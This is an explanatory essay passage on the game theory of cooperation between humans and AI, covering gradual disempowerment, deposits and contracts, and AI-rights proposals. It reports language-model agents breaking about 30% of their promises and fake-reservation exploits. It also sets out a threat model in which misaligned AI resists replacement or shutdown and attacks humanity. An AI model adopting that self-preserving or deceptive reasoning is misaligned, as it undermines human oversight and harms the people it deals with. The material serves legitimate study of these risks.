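People could lose their leverage without AI ever seizing power or consciously bargaining with them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't safely neglect them all.

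In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms pay people to work and have to make things that people want to buy. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, who then also have less influence as customers over what firms make. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, which would give the government less reason to listen to its citizens.

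Each step could make sense for whoever takes it. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and firms that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit opposing laws that would slow them down. Kulveit and colleagues therefore don't think it would be enough to make each AI system do what its designers intend. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

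They distinguish two possible outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy produces or how society changes. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI has outcompeted them for land, energy and raw materials. Mohseni's basic model would count the first outcome as a success if people had more than they did before AI. That is a low standard for anyone who thinks people should have a say in their own future.

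Nobody has seen a modern economy run without human labour, so there is little direct evidence for this argument. The closest comparison may be with countries that depend on oil revenue. Mohseni cites work by the political scientist Michael Ross to support the claim that states tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on taxing them. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive even when the state depends less on taxing its citizens' work. But Norway still needs people as officials, police and soldiers.

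## Which arrangements can hold unequal or changing partners together?

An arrangement helps only if it removes a partner's particular reason for cheating, leaving or attacking early. For example, a deposit does nothing to keep a partner who would be better off alone, and a court can't help once one partner is strong enough to ignore its rulings.

| Arrangement | Problem it addresses | When it fails |
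|---|---|---|
| Terms that adjust by an agreed rule | One partner's alternatives improve, so the old split no longer keeps it | Something changes that the rule doesn't cover, or a partner can manipulate the figure the rule uses |
| Deposit or hostage | A partner will gain by breaking its promise later | Breaking the promise gains more than the deposit is worth, or the holder keeps it |
| Gradual exchange | Whoever delivers first may get nothing back | Both know which exchange is the last, or the thing can't be divided |
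| Contract with an outside enforcer | Neither partner trusts the other's promise | The enforcer can't see the breach or is too weak to punish it |
| Commitment that others can verify | Neither partner trusts the other's promise, and there is no enforcer | Both commit to demands that can't both be met |
| Limit on the speed of power shifts | The declining partner expects much worse terms soon | The rising partner can grow in secret, or fears a third party more |

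Side payments and mergers, discussed earlier, can serve some of the same purposes.

### Rules for changing the terms

In the 12-unit example, A and B could agree at the start that A will always get 6 units or the best it could get elsewhere, whichever is larger, as long as B keeps at least 3. They then wouldn't have to argue about what is fair each time A's alternative improves, when each would probably favour the rule that benefits it.

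This rule gives A a reason to spend time collecting outside offers, or to invent them. Tying the terms to something neither partner can influence, such as a market price, is safer. The Fisher Body contract instead used a cost-plus price, which Fisher could influence through its own costs. Under any rule, a partner who would do better by leaving needs some other reason to stay.

### Deposits and hostages

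Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma only once, but each first gives a deposit of D to a third party, who returns it unless the depositor defects. If the other player cooperates, defecting is worth 5 − D instead of 5, and cooperating is worth 3. If the other player defects, defecting is worth 1 − D instead of 1, and cooperating is worth 0. Any deposit above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

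A deposit could also reassure a declining partner. In the earlier example where B's chance of winning a fight was about to fall to 0.4, A would gain 0.25 per period by cutting B's share of the prize from 0.6 to 0.35. At a discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth 2.5 in total. If A would forfeit a deposit worth more than 2.5 for making the cut, B can believe A's promise to keep the share at 0.6 and has no need to fight.

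Rulers used to give each other relatives as hostages for similar reasons. A hostage works best when the giver values it highly and the holder has no use for it, since the holder might otherwise be tempted to keep it. A third party can hold the deposit instead, but it has to be honest, and strong enough to refuse to return the deposit once A has become powerful. If A's gain from breaking the promise grows, the deposit has to grow too. A poor partner may not be able to afford one.

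### Exchanging a little at a time

Suppose B can supply goods that are worth 10 to A and cost B 6 to make, and they agree on a price of 8. If B delivers everything first, A can keep the goods and refuse to pay. If B instead makes ten equal monthly deliveries and A pays for each before the next, A can avoid paying only 0.8 before B stops. But if both know which delivery is the last, A has no reason to pay for it, so B won't make it. The same reasoning then rules out each earlier delivery, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end.

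A gains 0.2 from each delivery it pays for and saves 0.8 by not paying for one. If there is no fixed end, A keeps paying if 0.2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 0.8, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.8. Halving the size of the deliveries halves both the gain and the saving, so this threshold stays the same. Smaller deliveries help because they can be more frequent. If A's discount factor is 0.7 over a month, it is √0.7, or about 0.84, over half a month, so A would cheat on monthly deliveries but pay for fortnightly ones.

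Some things can't be handed over in parts. A partner who reveals the main idea behind an invention can't take it back if the other partner doesn't pay. Gradual exchange can also make cheating easier if each delivery makes the recipient stronger, as weapons or computing power might.

### What happened when AI agents wrote their own contracts

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated contracts that software then enforced. The models played a game on a board of 16 squares, mostly red and blue with a few green. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and otherwise scores nothing.

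On 20 of the 80 boards, both players could finish alone. On another 20, neither could finish without two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, only the red player could finish alone, which gave it a much better outside option.

In the main version, players couldn't swap chips directly. One could promise to pay for the other's later move, but could refuse when the time came. Six models, all from 2025, played against copies of themselves, with instructions to be selfish. They played with no contract and with three kinds of contract, which they had up to eight turns to negotiate before the game:

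- *A list of squares* states who pays for which square. A second language model turns the negotiation into a list, both players approve it, and software moves the chips automatically. A player who owes a chip and doesn't have one scores zero for the game, which works like a very large deposit.
- *A conversation* has no list. The second model rereads the whole negotiation at each turn and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
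- *A finishing payment* gives one player up to 20 of the other's points if the other reaches the goal.

| | No contract | List of squares | Conversation | Finishing payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players finished | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Joint score, as a share of the maximum | 77% | 89% | 75% | 78% |
| Both did better than alone (unequal boards only) | 0% | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| Promises broken outside the contract | 32% | 29% | 33% | 30% |

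Only the list of squares clearly helped. With it, the models made 38 per cent fewer promises that the contract didn't cover, because they relied on the contract instead. They still broke 29 per cent of the promises it didn't cover, so they weren't much more honest.

In another version, the players could swap chips on the spot, so they had less need to trust each other. Both players finished in 71 per cent of these games with the list, only slightly more than the 65 per cent without it. This fits the idea that contracts matter most when one side has to deliver before the other.

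On boards where both players needed help, both finished 46 per cent of the time with a conversational contract, compared with 61 per cent without any contract. The second model was accurate, with three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, although this count leaves out any moves it wrongly refused. The conversational contracts also covered about as many squares as the lists did, usually not quite enough for both players to finish. They failed because players then proposed fewer than half as many further deals, often thinking the contract had already taken care of everything.

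On the unequal boards, the list raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's, though both could have gained. Suppose the red player can finish alone in six moves and the blue player needs one red chip. Giving up the chip lowers the red player's score from 70 to 65 and raises the blue player's from 0 to 75. Any finishing payment between 5 and 75 would therefore leave both better off, and two copies of GPT-4.1 once agreed on 18. Yet with finishing payments, both players beat their solo scores on only a tenth of these boards.

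Contracts mattered most when a reliable model worked with an unreliable one. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with the much smaller Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other. When the Qwen model moved first, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, and GPT-4.1 averaged 3 points while the Qwen model averaged 52. With an enforced contract that listed squares, the averages rose to 49 and 65, so enforcement also helped the model that had broken most of its promises.

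Some boards also contain a small shift in power. If both squares next to the goal are the same colour, one player controls the other's final steps and may no longer need help. Players in this position broke 30 per cent of their promises without a contract and 21 per cent with a finishing payment. Otherwise the experiment doesn't test what happens when a partner grows stronger. Each pair played a board only once and couldn't renegotiate the contract, and enforcement was free and impossible to resist.

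When GPT-4.1 players could see each other's position during the negotiation, the stronger one secured a net payment of 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't. A weaker partner may therefore have good reason to refuse the transparency that would make a contract easier to enforce.

### Could contracts keep humans and AI at peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over harm, as companies already can. Goldstein also wrote the paper on war between humans and AI discussed earlier.

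They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan strategically, and have goals that people don't want them to have. Under current law such a system belongs to the company that made it. The company would gain by replacing it with a more obedient one, so the system has a reason to resist. Governments would take the company's side, which gives the system a reason to disempower people in general. Each side can either attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. The AI's payoff comes first:

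| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so people and the AI both attack. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't change its choice, because it already expects people to shut it down.

A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose people still make the AI work for them, but the law improves its treatment enough that the AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI then gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and people get more by exploiting it than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack had been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide. The AI would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, so no version of the right could work. People might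 also stop honouring the right, since the AI's gains from it reduce their own share.

Salib and Goldstein want the law to enforce many ordinary contracts between people and AI systems. People might, for example, offer computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each trade would benefit both sides, and a side that attacked would lose all the later ones. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

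Suppose trade adds 300 per round to each side's payoff. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 3,000 in total. Peace is then worth 6,000, compared with 5,000 for attacking a peaceful opponent. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since that gives it 1,000 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible but not certain, because each side here will keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade were worth 9,000 in total, 12.5% would be enough.

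Salib and Goldstein make an exception for AI that could reliably overpower humanity. It might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them, so neither trade nor law would restrain it. They expect AI to reach this point later than many people think, because even a very capable AI might gain by leaving some work to people. In Mohseni's model, though, people can remain useful and still get too little to live well.

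The exception can weaken the incentive for peace even before AI stops needing people. If each round brings an 11 per cent chance of that happening, the effective discount factor in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Trade is then worth 1,500, peace is worth 4,500, and attacking is again the better choice. Property rights could help AI systems become independent of people sooner by letting them build up their own resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights wouldn't prevent every conflict, and they also consider imposing legal duties on AI. They argue that the rights have to come first, which makes sense at least for fines, since a court can't fine a system that owns nothing.

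People could also take contract rights away, just as they could stop honouring a right not to be deleted. The reply is that they would then lose the benefits of trade. This argument is convincing for humanity as a whole but less so for a single company, which might profit from deleting its AI while everybody shared the risk of retaliation. Salib and Goldstein make the same point about companies that shut down AI systems today. Courts would therefore have to protect an AI's contracts even against the company that developed it.

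The payoffs are also assumptions. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the starting point might instead be a game in which each side would prefer peace if it could trust the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. They also say it might be wise to ban such systems until they can be made safe, but they doubt that a ban is politically feasible.

### Promises that others can check

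AI agents might be able to prove to one another what they will do, for example with tools that reveal how a model makes its decisions. They could then make believable promises without a court to enforce them. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes how this might work. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, published it in June 2026.

Suppose two AI agents are going to bargain over a resource, and each first commits to a program that determines what it will demand and what it will do if they fail to agree. The program can respond to the other agent's program. For example, A's program might demand everything if it can prove that B's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. A would then get everything against a program that always gives in, and presumably half against a copy of its own program. An agent with a *conditional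 commitment* like this doesn't have to make a rigid demand or yield to whoever commits first.

This could help the declining partner in Fearon's theory, whose threat to fight later wasn't believable. If A could inspect B's program and see that B would carry out its threat, A would keep giving B 0.6 of the prize. But A could also commit to fighting rather than giving B more than 0.35.

If two agents both commit early to demands that can't both be met, they will fight even though neither wanted to. Suppose they are dividing 100 units. If one commits early to demanding 70 and the other waits, the first gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both wait, each gets 50. If both commit early, they fight and each gets 10. If the other agent commits early with probability c, committing yields 70 − 60c on average and waiting yields 50 − 20c, so committing is better whenever c is below a half. If each agent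 commits early half the time, they fight in a quarter of cases and average 40 each, although both could have had 50 by waiting.

An agent might try to protect itself by refusing to learn what the other agent has committed to. The other agent then gains nothing from making an early demand, because the demand can't influence an agent that doesn't know about it. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because the other agent may also refuse to learn, and both may then commit to incompatible demands without knowing it.

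Agents could also attach a renegotiation clause to each commitment. If both find they have demanded 70, the clause could reduce both demands to 50. But once both have such a clause, each does better by committing early whatever the other does, so both will commit early and always depend on the clause to prevent a fight.

DiGiovanni's model identifies what agents would have to decide, but it doesn't predict how often they would fight. It assumes that commitments are fully credible, that neither side has private information, and that only two agents interact at a time. It also leaves out the choices of the agents' developers. A developer who retrains an agent could erase its commitment, so a partner would need to trust the developer as well as the program.

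### Partners that change at different speeds

A declining partner attacks if its power is about to fall too far in one step, so the most direct remedy is to make the decline more gradual. In the earlier example, peace was possible as long as B's chance of winning didn't fall from 0.6 to below 0.45 in one period. A larger drop would be possible if fighting were more destructive. If each side lost 1 by fighting instead of 0.5, B's chance could fall to about 0.34 without ruling out peace.

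Both limits assume that A is as generous as it can credibly promise to be. If it isn't, a more destructive fight hardly helps.

Partners can also differ in how quickly they change their behaviour. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers train and test AI as if the world wouldn't react to it. In one of their hypothetical cases, restaurant-booking systems learn to make fake reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and people can't get a table even though some are empty.

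They call this kind of behaviour *self-undermining*, because exploiting other people's habits gives them a reason to change those habits. If fake reservations gain a system's users five tables, but the restaurants' response loses them seven, the system harms its users in practice even though it did well in testing. The formal argument shows that this happens when others respond strongly enough and their response hurts the system, but not that they will always respond this way.

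Others may also respond too slowly. A developer can change an AI system within days, while an organisation may need months and a legislature years. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose B takes k rounds to notice that A is defecting and to retaliate. A gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 afterwards, so cooperating is better for A only if its discount factor, δ, is high enough that δᵏ is at least 0.5. The minimum discount factor is 0.5 if B responds after one round, 0.93 after ten and 0.986 after fifty. A system that can find a new way to cheat before its partner has dealt with the last one may never face retaliation. This weakens the claim that exploitation undermines itself.

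It also strengthens the case for Trivedi and colleagues' proposal to design institutions along with the AI systems that will operate in them. These could include reputation systems, bidding rules that change as the agents learn, and "digital institutions" that judge agents' behaviour as fast as the agents act. In the example, such institutions would reduce k. A deposit could compensate for a slow response. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a ten-round delay, A would cooperate if it stood to lose a deposit of about 17.4 when B found out.

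Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition may not drive out uncooperative systems, because it rewards cooperation only if partners can recognise each other, reputations last, and there is time to correct mistakes. A developer can undermine these conditions by retraining an AI system or running it through an intermediary that hides who is responsible. They also doubt that existing laws are enough, since a capable system can look for loopholes faster than regulators can close them. They see problems, too, with relying on a single well-aligned system, which some think would be easier to oversee than many interacting ones. It would still face people and organisations that adapt to it, and nothing would be left to correct it if its alignment were slightly wrong.

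These replies make a good case that institutions are necessary, but there is less evidence that the proposed ones would work. Many of the paper's examples show people, companies and algorithms adapting to one another, but few show a faster institution keeping up with them.

Speed also has a drawback, because a rule that is easy to change is harder to rely on. In the biological models, the slower-evolving partner sometimes gets the larger share because it can't change quickly. An AI system deciding whether to trust a contract with people would have more reason to rely on a law that takes years to repeal than on one that an official can rewrite overnight. The best institutions might therefore detect cheating quickly but change their basic rules slowly. Courts work somewhat like this, since a judge can freeze a bank account within days but can't abolish the law of contract.
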